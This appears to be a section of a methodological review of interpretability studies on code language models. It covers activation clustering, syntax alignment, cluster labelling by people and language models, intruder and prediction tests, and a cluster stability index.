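Here p(s) is the share of tokens with spelling s. Suppose `total` occurs 50 times as a variable and 50 times as a method. One cluster contains 45 of the variable uses and 5 of the method uses, and another contains the rest. Knowing the cluster then removes 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the tag. If all 100 occurrences were in one cluster, knowing the cluster would remove none. A clustering based only on spelling scores zero on this test, however well it scores on alignment.

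*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* runs a related test on English. Its method learns a codebook of 400 vectors that links a lower layer to a higher one, and assigns each token to one of them. The test checks whether the same word is assigned to different vectors in texts with different labels, such as positive and negative film reviews. It includes only words that occur at least ten times and whose three most common vectors account for at least half of their occurrences. A word passes if its most common vector differs between labels.

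Between 28 and 76 per cent of the content words passed, depending on the model and the dataset. In RoBERTa, "entertainment" was assigned to one vector in a negative review and to another in a positive one. Of the tokens assigned to the first vector, 91 per cent came from negative reviews, and 97 per cent of those assigned to the second came from positive ones. RoBERTa, which had been fine-tuned to recognise these labels, also had the highest rate. LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 had no such training, and their rates were between 28 and 58 per cent.

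These rates need a baseline that the study does not give. If a word occurs five times under each label and each occurrence is assigned to one of two vectors at random, the most common vector will differ between the labels half of the time. Shuffling the labels among the occurrences of each word would show how many words pass by chance. The study uses shuffling for another measure, the share of a vector's tokens that come from one label. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, that share was higher than with shuffled assignments.

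The labels describe whole texts rather than grammar, so the result does not show that clusters of code separate syntactic roles. The procedure would be easy to adapt to code, though. A researcher could replace the positive and negative reviews with `<` as a comparison and `<` in a generic type, then shuffle the role tags among tokens with the same spelling to get the chance level. For a decoder, the sample must leave out tokens whose role only becomes clear from the code that follows.

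### Results by model and layer

The table gives the scores at the 85 per cent threshold. The total numbers of tags follow from the published counts and percentages.

| Model and training | Aligned clusters, of 350 | Covered tags | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, before fine-tuning | 332 | 36 of 72 | 0.724 |
| CodeBERT, syntax tags | 342 | 55 of 72 | 0.871 |
| CodeBERT, compile-error detection | 312 | 27 of 72 | 0.633 |
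| CodeBERT, language classification | 308 | 21 of 165 | 0.504 |
| UniXcoder, before fine-tuning | 103 | 6 of 72 | 0.189 |
| UniXcoder, syntax tags | 344 | 49 of 72 | 0.832 |
| UniXcoder, compile-error detection | 261 | 20 of 72 | 0.512 |
| UniXcoder, language classification | 240 | 24 of 163 | 0.416 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, no further fine-tuning | 285 | 21 of 72 | 0.553 |

UniXcoder has by far the lowest score before fine-tuning, which is surprising because it is the only one of the three models trained on flattened syntax trees. This does not show that it encodes the least grammar, because its last layer may not represent the whole model well. Sharma and colleagues report that UniXcoder's alignment drops sharply in the deeper layers, whereas that of CodeBERT and DeepSeek-Coder declines gradually. A few oversized dimensions in the last layer could also dominate the distances and produce clusters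 that do not reflect grammar. Standardising the activations and clustering them again would test this second explanation.

DeepSeek-Coder is at a disadvantage because it is a decoder and can't use the code that follows a token. Its clusters therefore can't match some tags, even if the model represents the relevant information elsewhere. For these reasons, the scores don't rank the three models fairly.

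Sharma and colleagues found that the match with syntax peaks in the early and middle layers, then levels off or declines slightly. Sajjad and colleagues found a later peak in English models, in layers 8 to 10 of 12. The peak may come earlier for code because neighbouring tokens often settle the grammar, making it easier to resolve, or because the tags follow from spelling, which is available from the start. Scores for the embedding layer would help decide between these explanations.

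Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, also found syntax in the early layers of two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but they used classifiers instead of clusters. They trained a probe on each layer to predict the type of a node in the syntax tree. The lower layers mainly encoded the syntax of particular languages, and fine syntactic detail was weakest in the middle layers. These results agree with Sharma and colleagues about the early layers but not about the middle ones. The two studies used different models and methods, so the disagreement can't be traced to a single cause.

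### Fine-tuning on the same labels

Training CodeBERT to predict syntax tags raised its score from 0.724 to 0.871. Almost all of the increase came from coverage, which rose from 36 to 55 tags, while the number of aligned clusters rose by only 10. In UniXcoder, both alignment and coverage increased greatly. Sharma and colleagues conclude that structural training makes the model's internal organisation more coherent.

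The increase is much less informative than it looks, because the researchers tested the clusters on the labels they had just trained the model to predict. A tagging model typically computes a score for each tag from the last activation h:

scores = W h + b

Training changes both W and the layers below so that the correct tag gets the highest score. This pulls activations with the same tag into the same region. When K-Means then finds groups that match the tags, it recovers the labels the researchers supplied. The match confirms that the training worked, but it is not evidence of concepts the model had formed by itself.

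Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, show how much fine-tuning can change the share of clusters that match a part of speech. In the original BERT, this share was at most 23 per cent in any layer. Training the model to tag parts of speech raised it to about 84 per cent, while training on film-review sentiment lowered it to below 5 per cent in the final layers.

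Sharma and colleagues also probably clustered code that the tagging model had already seen with its labels. They used 3,600 programs to train the model and 400 to validate it, and they list the same total, 4,000, for extracting activations with the same kind of tags. If these are the same programs, the higher score could include some memorised tags.

A better test would use new programs and distinctions that the labels do not contain. For example, a researcher could train CodeBERT with one tag for all operators and check whether comparison and arithmetic operators separate more clearly than they did before this training. Any improvement could not come directly from the labels, because they give both kinds of operator the same tag.

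Even after CodeBERT is trained on the tags, its clusters do not cover 17 of the 72. The model may not have learned these tags, but a simpler explanation may be that the frequency filter removed most of their tokens, or that they had too few tokens to get their own K-Means centre. The lack of a matching cluster is therefore weak evidence that a model does not represent a tag.

The other two tasks, compile-error detection and language classification, ask for one answer per program, and fine-tuning on either one lowered CodeBERT's score. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a shift from syntax towards more abstract concepts. But UniXcoder's score rose from 0.189 to 0.512 with compile-error detection and to 0.416 with language classification, which contradicts their interpretation as a general rule. Perhaps any fine-tuning fixes whatever makes UniXcoder's original last layer so hard to cluster.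 Two models and apparently one training run per task are too few to show what these tasks do in general.

### Prefixes, suffixes and capitals

Sharma and colleagues also counted clusters whose tokens share a spelling pattern, using an 80 per cent threshold. The table shows the percentages for layer 12 of each model. `rowTotal` is in camel case, and `RowTotal` is in Pascal case. The substring column counts clusters whose tokens share a sequence of more than three characters.

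| Model and training | Prefix | Suffix | Substring | Camel case | Pascal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 30.6 | 21.7 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| CodeBERT, syntax tags | 35.1 | 34.3 | 26.0 | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| CodeBERT, compile-error detection | 37.1 | 34.0 | 14.9 | 3.7 | 10.6 |
| CodeBERT, language classification | 12.3 | 9.4 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| UniXcoder, before fine-tuning | 10.6 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
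| UniXcoder, syntax tags | 32.3 | 29.4 | 25.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| UniXcoder, compile-error detection | 34.3 | 29.7 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 10.0 |
| UniXcoder, language classification | 22.6 | 19.4 | 12.0 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, no further fine-tuning | 26.0 | 20.6 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 8.6 |

About a third of CodeBERT's clusters share a prefix even in the last layer. A cluster can share both a prefix and a suffix, so the columns can't be added up. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model builds spelling into larger grammatical groups, as when variable names with the same ending form a cluster. That is plausible, but an algorithm that followed spelling alone would produce the same cluster. The count may also include clusters with only one spelling, which would share a prefix automatically.

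The number of spelling patterns rises and falls with the syntax scores in several places. UniXcoder's clusters have few spelling patterns and match few syntax tags before fine-tuning, but have many of both after training on syntax tags. This may be because spelling and tags largely coincide in code, or because better-organised clusters score higher on every measure. Counting the syntactically aligned clusters whose members share no spelling pattern could help separate these explanations, but the published tables list the two kinds of match separately and don't show the overlap.

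According to the text, compile-error detection reduces both lexical and syntactic alignment. But in the table, among CodeBERT's spelling patterns, shared substrings became less common while shared prefixes, shared suffixes and Pascal case became more common.

The way a model splits words can greatly affect its clusters. In English, Sajjad and colleagues found that the share of clusters with a common suffix ranged from 1 per cent in a version of BERT to 25 per cent in XLM-R, a multilingual model. They attribute the difference to multilingual models splitting words into smaller pieces. Clusters that matched a pattern of capitals may have reflected meaning as much as form, since more than 98 per cent of them consisted of names of people, places and the like. In Java, capitals may similarly mark the difference between a class and a variable.

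### Clusters that match no tag

Some clusters remain unmatched. Sharma and colleagues interpret many of these as mixtures of finer concepts, such as control flow, error handling and the use of names, and suggest that the mixtures may be higher-level abstractions. Sajjad and colleagues observed similar mixtures in English. One unmatched cluster combined country names with related adjectives, and they could explain most of the unmatched clusters as combinations of three known categories.

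However, combining categories makes an explanation much easier to find. With 72 tags there are 59,640 possible sets of three, and a poor K-Means cluster will often fit one of them. Random clusters of the same sizes would show how often this happens by chance. A cluster that mixes categories should also count as an abstraction only if there is a reason they belong together, such as a shared role in the program.

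### Do clusters cross programming languages?

Sharma and colleagues write that the number of unaligned groups drops to "just 2 to 3" after training on language classification, and that these groups often contain patterns shared by several languages. They suggest that the model trades some syntactic precision for concepts that cross languages.

Their own table shows no such drop. After fine-tuning, the number of unaligned clusters rose from 18 to 42 at the 85 per cent threshold, from 22 to 55 at 90 per cent and from 36 to 77 at 95 per cent. The sentence refers to a chart of semantic labels, which describe what tokens do in a program, so "2 to 3" may count clusters that received no clear semantic label. That would explain the discrepancy, but the figure would then not measure alignment with syntax tags.

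Comparing the figures before and after training is risky because the data also changed. For language classification, Sharma and colleagues clustered code in six languages, and the number of possible tags rose from 72 to about 165. Different grammars can use different tags for similar things, which makes full coverage harder to reach. If the 21 covered tags had come from a set of 72, the score would have been 0.586 instead of 0.504. The tables do not include CodeBERT's clusters for the same six-language code before fine-tuning, so readers can't separate the effect of the training from that of the new data.

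Even an accurate count of unaligned clusters would not test the claim. Sharma and colleagues mention a cluster of keywords that define functions, such as `function` in JavaScript and `def` in Python. This cluster crosses languages, but it may count as unaligned because its tokens have different Tree-sitter types. A cluster of only Java names would count as aligned even though it covers a single language. The right test is to count the languages in each cluster, compare the result with the mix in the whole sample, and repeat this for the original model. It should leave out tokens such as `if` and `(`, which most of the languages spell the same way.

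One could also expect the opposite result, because a model that has to identify a program's language benefits from keeping languages apart. When Durrani and colleagues trained BERT on sentiment, the final layers developed clusters whose words came almost entirely from positive sentences or almost entirely from negative ones. The original BERT had no such clusters. Training on language classification could similarly produce clusters specific to one language, and the cluster that groups `<` with PHP opening tags looks like one.

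### Shared concepts in other code models

Several studies that didn't use clustering suggest that language models share concepts between programming languages. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to translate short programs, and decoded the activations of the intermediate layers as if they were the final output. When CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, words such as "range" and "until" appeared in the middle of the network. These words occur in other programming languages and in English, but they are keywords in neither Java nor Rust, so spelling can't easily explain this example. The model seems to have represented the idea of a range before it chose the Rust notation.

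Kargaran and colleagues also measured how well whole programs align across seven languages. They had 581 snippets, each available in all seven, and computed one averaged activation per snippet. The score for a pair of languages is the share of snippets whose activation is closer to their own translation's than to any other snippet's. The scores rose through most of the network, averaging about 0.9 just before the final layer.

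Spelling is also a problem here, because the programs come from a teaching website whose translations keep the same variable names and often the same comments. A method that compared only the names could match many translations correctly. The rise across layers suggests that the models do more than compare names, but renaming the variables in one of the two languages would be a much stronger test.

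North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, in *Beyond Syntax*, trained probes to predict a variable's type from the activation of its name. They trained each probe on Python, Java or Go and tested it on all three. Accuracy on the other two languages was 95 to 100 per cent in Llama 2 7B and GPT-J 6B, and 72 to 99 per cent in the smaller Pythia 2.8B. They also found attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that linked names to their types in all three languages. When they switched these heads off, the probes trained on Python did much worse in every language. The probes trained on Java still recognised types in Java with 85 to 98 per cent accuracy, but did worse on the other languages. The models therefore seem to have both shared and language-specific information about types.

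These experiments used small sets of generated code, and the three languages share some type names, such as `int`. If the heads copy information about the word `int` to the variable, a probe can recognise it in any of the languages even if the model has no more abstract representation of an integer. Separate results for types with different names, such as `str` in Python and `String` in Java, would give better evidence.

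Attempts to find neurons specific to one programming language have produced conflicting results. Kargaran and colleagues looked for neurons that are active mostly for one or two languages. They could not isolate neurons for C# or Java, which align closely with several other languages. Yin and colleagues argue that shared keywords and names bias this measure. When they used it to identify supposed JavaScript neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and switched those neurons off, the model's success rate on JavaScript problems rose from 40.9 to 47.1 per cent. Switching off the supposed Python neurons reduced success by 36 per cent in JavaScript but by only 8 per cent in Python.

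Their own measure multiplies a neuron's activation strength by its influence on the prediction error. Using it, they identified fewer than 0.7 per cent of Llama's neurons as specific to one language, and switching off a language's neurons mainly damaged the model's performance in that language. They also found a set of neurons that the model needs for all five languages they studied. These results support a mixture of shared and language-specific parts, and show that how much sharing researchers find depends heavily on how they measure activity.

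Yin and colleagues conclude that the representations shared by different languages are in the middle layers, and North and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Sharma and colleagues looked for clusters that span several languages in the final layers of a model they had trained to tell languages apart. The middle layers of the original CodeBERT, run on the same six-language code, would be a better place to look.

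## Naming clusters with people and language models

Tree-sitter's tags can show that `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow` are all function names, but not that all four are mathematical. Sharma and colleagues point out that code has no widely accepted set of semantic labels to compare clusters with. Somebody therefore has to read each cluster and decide what its tokens have in common.

### Three annotators and 279 clusters

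Dalvi and colleagues developed a procedure for this on BERT. They drew 279 of the 1,000 clusters in its final layer at random and showed them to three annotators. Each cluster appeared as a word cloud, with frequent words in larger type, next to the sentences that contained the words. The annotators answered two questions:

- Is the cluster meaningful?
- Could it form one meaningful group with its sibling, the neighbouring cluster in the tree?

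Annotators could answer yes, no or don't know. Those who answered yes also named the group, using either a label from earlier rounds or a new one. The labels run from general to specific, so a cluster of ice-hockey terms is labelled semantic, then entertainment, then sport, then ice hockey. A final consolidation step settled disagreements.

In the final answers, 243 of the 279 clusters (87.1 per cent) counted as meaningful. The standard was fairly low, because words that were similar only in spelling also counted, and the instructions gave a group of two-digit numbers as an example of a meaningful cluster. The instructions also told annotators to look for shared meaning first and grammar second, which may be another reason, besides the removal of grammatical words, why so many labels are semantic.

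### Fleiss' kappa

If most clusters are meaningful, annotators who almost always answer yes will often agree without looking closely. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed share of matching answers. Pₑ is the share we would expect if the annotators answered at random but gave each answer as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

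Observed agreement on the first question was 91.7 per cent. The final answers were 87.1 per cent yes and 12.9 per cent no, so chance agreement is 0.871² + 0.129² = 0.775 and kappa is (0.917 − 0.775) / (1 − 0.775) = 0.63. The published kappa is 0.61, probably because the annotators' own share of yes answers differed slightly from the final share. The published kappa for the second question is 0.64. Both published values count as "substantial" agreement on a common scale.

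However, these figures compare each annotator with the consolidated answer, not with the other two annotators. The consolidated answer partly reflects the annotator's own vote, which raises the agreement. If three annotators chose between two labels at random by tossing coins, and the majority became the final answer, each would match it 75 per cent of the time, giving a kappa of 0.5.

Dalvi and colleagues don't say how they consolidated the answers. If they took the majority answer, yes or no, a match rate of 91.7 per cent means that one annotator dissented on about a quarter of the clusters. Any two annotators would have agreed on about 83 per cent of clusters, giving a kappa of only about 0.26. That would be much weaker evidence that different people see the same thing in a cluster.

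### Labels for clusters of code

Sharma and colleagues first asked senior computer science students with Java experience to label clusters from lists of tokens and example lines of code. The students labelled 500 clusters, but labelling many more this way would have been too slow, so the researchers switched to GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI.

Early prompts to GPT-4o contained only the tokens, because of input limits. Without context, GPT-4o labelled `<` as an "Opening Bracket". The character can look like one, but in this cluster it restricted a type, as in `List<String> names`. No annotator could have known this from the token alone. Later prompts included the lines containing the tokens, and a line like `List<String> names` makes the role of `<` clear.

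The final prompt also contained worked examples. One gives the tokens `returnBuffer` and `concatBuffer` with lines of code that append text to them. The sample answer has the label "Buffer Manipulation", tags such as "String Concatenation", and a short description. GPT-4o had to return the same three parts for each new cluster, with three to five tags. The researchers didn't report separate tests of the context, examples and special rules they added, so we don't know how much the context alone contributed.

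Some of the prompt's rules limit what the labels can show. The prompt fixes "Opening Parenthesis" as the label for `(`, so a cluster of parentheses from method calls and one from calculations would get the same label, even if CodeBERT had separated them. The prompt's question about the tokens' role also doesn't offer the answer that they have no role in common, which the annotators of the BERT clusters could give.

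The labelling produced 1,724 raw labels, which Sharma and colleagues reduced to 43 standard semantic tags through manual filtering and frequency analysis. They call the resulting dataset of clusters and labels CodeConceptNet.

A short list of tags makes clusters easier to count, but it can hide groups that nobody had thought of. Such a group is likely to have a rare label, and filtering by frequency removes rare labels first. An annotator with a fixed list will also tend to put an unfamiliar group under the nearest tag. In CodeBERT, 21 clusters fitted no tag well enough and were marked "Unclear Behavioral Role".

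The list of 43 tags also affects comparisons between models. The 25 most common tags cover the vast majority of clusters in all three code models, which the researchers interpret as strong conceptual convergence. But with only 43 tags to choose from, some overlap is inevitable. The researchers could measure how much by shuffling the tokens among each model's clusters and labelling the shuffled clusters the same way.

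It is also unclear which language model assigned the published tags. Sharma and colleagues name GPT-4o when they describe the procedure and its evaluation, but they name Gemini 2.0 Flash when they list the annotation settings, and say it used a dictionary of semantic labels. Perhaps GPT-4o wrote the free labels and Gemini then sorted the clusters into the 43 tags. If so, the evaluation of GPT-4o's labels would not measure the accuracy of the tags in the dataset.

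### One annotator's verdict

That evaluation found 95.8 per cent of GPT-4o's labels acceptable. It rated 83.2 per cent of the semantic labels and 38.4 per cent of the syntactic labels as better than the students' labels. The main text attributes these judgements to "human annotators", but according to the appendix a single expert, who already knew the list of categories, filled in the questionnaire. With one annotator there is no agreement to measure, and a second expert might have been much stricter. (The separate user study on explanations had three annotators.)

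The questionnaire may also have favoured GPT-4o. Its questions name GPT-4o, so the expert apparently knew which labels came from the model. For the semantic comparison, at least three of GPT-4o's tags had to be very good and better than the human ones. This suits a model told to produce three to five tags, and it is unclear whether the students had to supply as many. The expert was never asked directly whether a label was accurate. The closest question was whether the new prompt had turned an unacceptable label into an acceptable one.

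The syntactic result is hard to interpret because the expert could also answer "same". The published figures don't show how many of the other 61.6 per cent of GPT-4o's syntactic labels were ties and how many were worse than the students' labels.

Hiding the source of each label would make the comparison fairer, but evaluators might still prefer a better-written label to one that describes the tokens more accurately. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), evaluators compared short labels for segments of text without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. They chose the model's label in 58 of 95 comparisons and described such labels as concise, specific and well formulated. The paper suggests that this polish may explain the preference.

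### Why an acceptable label is weak evidence

A label can be true of every token in a cluster without explaining why the cluster contains those tokens and not others. For example, "Data Processing Variables" would be a fluent and accurate name for a cluster containing `sum`, `scanner`, `i` and `result`, but it would fit thousands of other tokens in the sample equally well.

A language model that checks labels may be too lenient to detect this. *CodeGraph* (2026) evaluates labels more carefully than a single expert's verdict does, though its labels are for whole source files. Several people accepted or rejected candidate labels for 127 files, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Six language models then judged the same labels. The best, Devstral-2, agreed with people in 80.6 per cent of cases and accepted 96.0 per cent of the labels that people had accepted.

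Devstral-2's precision, the share of its accepted labels that people had also accepted, was 82.1 per cent. Together these figures imply that people had accepted about 78 per cent of all labels, and that Devstral-2 accepted roughly 73 per cent of the labels they had rejected. Its F1 score, which combines this precision with its recall of 96.0 per cent, was 88.5 per cent. Accepting every label would have given an F1 score of about 87.5 per cent.

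One way to detect such leniency is to mix random groups of tokens with the real clusters and have annotators judge both without knowing which is which. Suppose half of the groups are real concepts and 95.8 per cent of these get an acceptable label. If 80 per cent of the random groups also get one, the probability that a group with an acceptable label is real is 54.5 per cent, only slightly above the initial 50 per cent. If 20 per cent do, the probability is 83 per cent. Neither the study of BERT nor the study of code models reports such a control, so we can't tell which case is closer to theirs.

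The random groups have to be hard to tell from real clusters. A group drawn from the whole sample would mix numbers, names and operators, and almost any annotator would reject it. A fairer control for the cluster of mathematical functions would be a random set of other function names that occur about as often.

### Finding the intruder

An intruder test requires no label. The reader sees several members of a group and one outsider, and has to pick the outsider. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted this idea from a 2009 test of topic models, which are programs that sort words into topics. They used it on 56 features from sparse autoencoders they had trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model.

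In each trial, the reader saw five excerpts with marked tokens and had to pick out the one in which a feature was not active. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Paulo and Belrose acted as the human readers and were right 65 per cent of the time on average. A third of the features scored above 80 per cent, and one in seven scored below 30.

They also gave the test to language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as the human readers did, with a correlation of 0.85, although it usually scored lower than they did. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B found the outsider only 27 per cent of the time. A capable language model could therefore do most of the reading, but researchers should first compare it with people on a sample of code clusters.

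Testing each cluster separately takes many trials. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 141 features of a protein structure model, with 24 to 54 trials per feature. Only 61 features beat chance at the 5 per cent significance level, and about seven would be expected to do so by luck. We can infer little about code from the pass rate for proteins, but the trial counts are a useful guide. With 24 trials for each of 350 clusters, a study of code would need 8,400 trials, which is feasible for a language model.

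In code, the choice of outsider determines what the test measures. If the marked tokens in four lines are `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow`, and the fifth is `+`, the reader can find the outsider from syntax alone. If the fifth is `println`, which prints text, the reader has to notice that the other four are mathematical. To test whether a cluster captures one role of `<`, a researcher could show four lines from that cluster that use `<` for comparison and one line from another cluster that uses it in a generic type.

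### Judgements of clusters and codebooks

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* uses both language models and people to compare its codebook with clustering on English text. In the first test, four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were given a text, the class that the studied model had predicted for it (such as a positive review), and words or sentences representing the concept behind the text's most influential token. They rated how well the concept supported the prediction, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

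The average rating was 1.89 for the codebook, 1.82 for a single-layer version, 1.80 for a sparse autoencoder, and 1.68 for clustering. All four are below 2, which stood for "fair". The difference between the codebook and clustering is only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the ratings.

The judges' rankings of the methods also differed considerably. The paper measures their agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.533 overall, ranging from 0.900 for online comments to 0.225 for news.

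The prompt made high ratings easier to reach because it told the judges to be flexible and accept concepts that were not perfectly precise. The judges also knew the prediction in advance, so they could look for words that fitted it.

The human test avoided this problem. Fourteen people saw word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews, but they did not see the sentences or the model's predictions. They used each cloud to guess whether the model had predicted a positive or a negative review.

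| Source of the word cloud | Correct guesses | Fleiss' kappa | Average confidence, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 78.2% | 0.864 | 8.4 |
| Clustering | 54.1% | 0.59 | 6.0 |

With the clusters, people did little better than chance at guessing the sentiment the model had predicted. Their answers agreed moderately well with one another because they tended to see the same sentiment in a word cloud, even though the model had often predicted a different one. Annotators can therefore reach a moderate kappa with interpretations that are mostly useless for predicting what the model does.

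The codebook's advantage is large but based on few cases. Since the 14 people gave nearly the same answers for the codebook, their 266 guesses amount to little more than 19 independent ones. The percentages correspond to about 15 correct sentences for the codebook and 10 for clustering. The test also measured only whether a cloud conveys a sentiment, so a coherent cluster of actors' names could fail it.

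### Predicting unseen tokens from a label

A researcher can test a label by asking a second reader to predict which unseen tokens belong to the cluster. For K-Means, the researcher sets aside some programs before clustering and later assigns each of their tokens to the cluster with the nearest centre. The reader sees only the label and a line of code with one token marked, and decides whether that token belongs to the cluster.

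Several studies of sparse autoencoders use a similar design. In *C²R* (2026), one language model describes a feature, and a second uses the description to judge whether the feature would be active in unseen samples. Human annotators receive the same activating and unseen samples for comparison. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct each write descriptions and test the other's. This makes a description less likely to pass just because the models that write and test it share the same tendencies.

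A vague label can still score highly on such a test. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), GPT-4o read a description of a feature and 25 excerpts, 10 that strongly activated the feature and 15 random ones. On average, it recognised at least 88 per cent of the activating excerpts and rejected at least 88 per cent of the random ones.

Suppose a reader achieves exactly these rates using the label of an average code cluster, which has 886 of the sample's 310,000 tokens. Across the whole sample, the reader would correctly select about 780 tokens and wrongly select about 37,000, so only about 2 per cent of the selected tokens would belong to the cluster.

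Random tokens from outside a cluster are also easy to reject. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds harder examples, in which a similar feature is active but the tested one is not. In code, these could be tokens with the same syntax tag from a neighbouring cluster. The label "function name" would distinguish the cluster from random tokens but not from other function names, while "mathematical function" could do both. *DECODE* (2026) notes that showing only examples that activate a feature does not test whether a description is specific to it.

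The way a test is built can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, in which a language model reads a description and decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt fit it. The software had cut the excerpts around each feature's strongest activation, so this activation was on the middle token in 91.3 per cent of the positive examples.

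Chen wrote a rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using the description or the text. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative examples) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. The exact size of this advantage is uncertain because the stored tests don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. Under a different assumption about the marks, the rule scored 0.880. In the few examples where the rule was wrong, the language models rarely gave the same answer, but a score that such a rule can beat is still poor evidence that a description is accurate.

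Wrong labels provide a baseline for scoring the right ones. On excerpts cut at random positions, one scorer's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it read the correct descriptions, but at 0.013 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the features. A study of code could also give the reader the label of another cluster with the same syntax tag, and report the scores for both the right and wrong labels. It should use the same procedure for every model it compares, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the testing procedure account for most of the variation in such scores.

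Sharma and colleagues report none of these tests for CodeConceptNet. They provide the clusters and labels with their paper, so other researchers could run an intruder test without running the code models again. A test that involves predicting unseen tokens would also require new activations.

A label should also hold when a text's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) selects features whose labels describe meaning and checks whether they still respond to reworded or translated versions of the same sentence. In code, a variable in a cluster labeled "loop counter" should stay in that cluster when a programmer renames it from `i` to `position`. If it moves to another cluster, "short variable name" may have been the more accurate label.

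## Testing whether clusters are stable

A cluster that appears once may be an accident, so researchers repeat the clustering with something changed and check whether the same clusters appear again. Changing the random start of K-Means tests only the algorithm, because the activations stay the same. Changing the sample of code tests whether a cluster depends on particular programs, and changing the model tests whether it is peculiar to one network. Editing the code without changing its behaviour, such as by renaming `i` to `position`, tests which properties of the code the activations respond to.

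Sharma and colleagues measured only the effect of edits to the code. They compared their three models by semantic labels and alignment scores rather than by the clusters' members, and they don't report repeating the clustering with different starts or samples. Without such repeats, the results for edited code are hard to interpret.

### The Cluster Sensitivity Index

The Cluster Sensitivity Index, or CSI, measures how much a set of clusters changes. It uses the Jaccard similarity of two clusters, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of tokens in either:

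J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose the clusters {a, b, c, d} and {e, f} become {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} after an edit. The table compares each old cluster with each new one.

| Old cluster | Similarity to {a, b, c} | Similarity to {d, e, f} |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d} | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| {e, f} | 0/5 = 0 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

K-Means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 212 in the next. The CSI therefore pairs each old cluster with exactly one new cluster and uses the pairing π with the highest total similarity:

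CSI = 1 − (1/K) Σᵢ J(cᵢ, π(cᵢ))

In the example, the best pairing has similarities of 0.75 and 0.67, so the CSI is 1 − (0.75 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.29. A CSI of 0 means that every cluster returned unchanged.

Two clusters allow two pairings, but 350 allow about 10⁷⁴⁰. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. It converts each similarity to a dissimilarity, 1 − J, and subtracts the lowest value in each row from every value in that row, then does the same for columns. This doesn't change which pairing is best, because every pairing uses one value from each row and column. In the example, the values become 0 and 0.58 in the first row and 0.67 and 0 in the second. The two zeros are in different rows and columns, so they give the best pairing. If there are too few such zeros, the algorithm keeps adjusting the values in a similar way until there are enough.

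The matching with the highest total can differ from the one a person would choose. If {a, b, c} and {d} become {a, b, d} and {c}, most people would match the two large clusters, for a total of 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm instead matches {a, b, c} with {c} and {d} with {a, b, d}, for a total of 0.67. Small clusters are most prone to such odd matches.

One-to-one pairing also penalizes merged clusters heavily. Suppose {`==`, `!=`} and {`<`, `>`} merge while {`abs`, `max`, `floor`, `pow`} splits into two pairs. Each old cluster has a similarity of 0.5 to some new cluster, but only one of the two operator clusters can be paired with the merged one. The other gets a similarity of 0, so the CSI is 0.67 instead of the 0.5 it would be if both could be paired with it. The old and new clusterings may both be sensible, at different levels of detail.

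### Results for eleven edits

Sharma and colleagues report one CSI for each of eleven edits. Their appendix lists the edits by name without defining them, and the table does not identify the model or layer.

| Edit | Average similarity | CSI |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting canonical identifiers | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Negating Boolean expressions | 0.768 | 0.232 |
| Introducing pointers | 0.734 | 0.266 |
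| Replacing switch statements with conditionals | 0.699 | 0.301 |
| Reassigning the scope of variables | 0.679 | 0.321 |
| Renaming identifiers | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| Varying the case of identifiers | 0.672 | 0.328 |
| Minimal changes of case | 0.666 | 0.334 |
| Inserting statements that do nothing | 0.585 | 0.416 |
| Inserting instrumentation | 0.560 | 0.440 |
| Reordering statements | 0.532 | 0.469 |

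Two clusters of equal size with a similarity of 0.675 share about 81 per cent of their members, and two with a similarity of 0.532 share about 69 per cent. Unrelated sets of 350 equal clusters would have an average similarity below 0.01. The clusters after each edit therefore clearly resemble those before it.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the clusters are "semantically grounded and robust to superficial changes". They write that attribution scores, by contrast, often fluctuate under such edits, but they report no attribution scores for these eleven edits.

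They also write that structural edits, such as reordering statements and reassigning scope, disrupt the clusters more than name changes do. This is true on average, but the high average comes from reordering and the two kinds of insertion. The other four structural edits, including scope reassignment, have a lower CSI than renaming.

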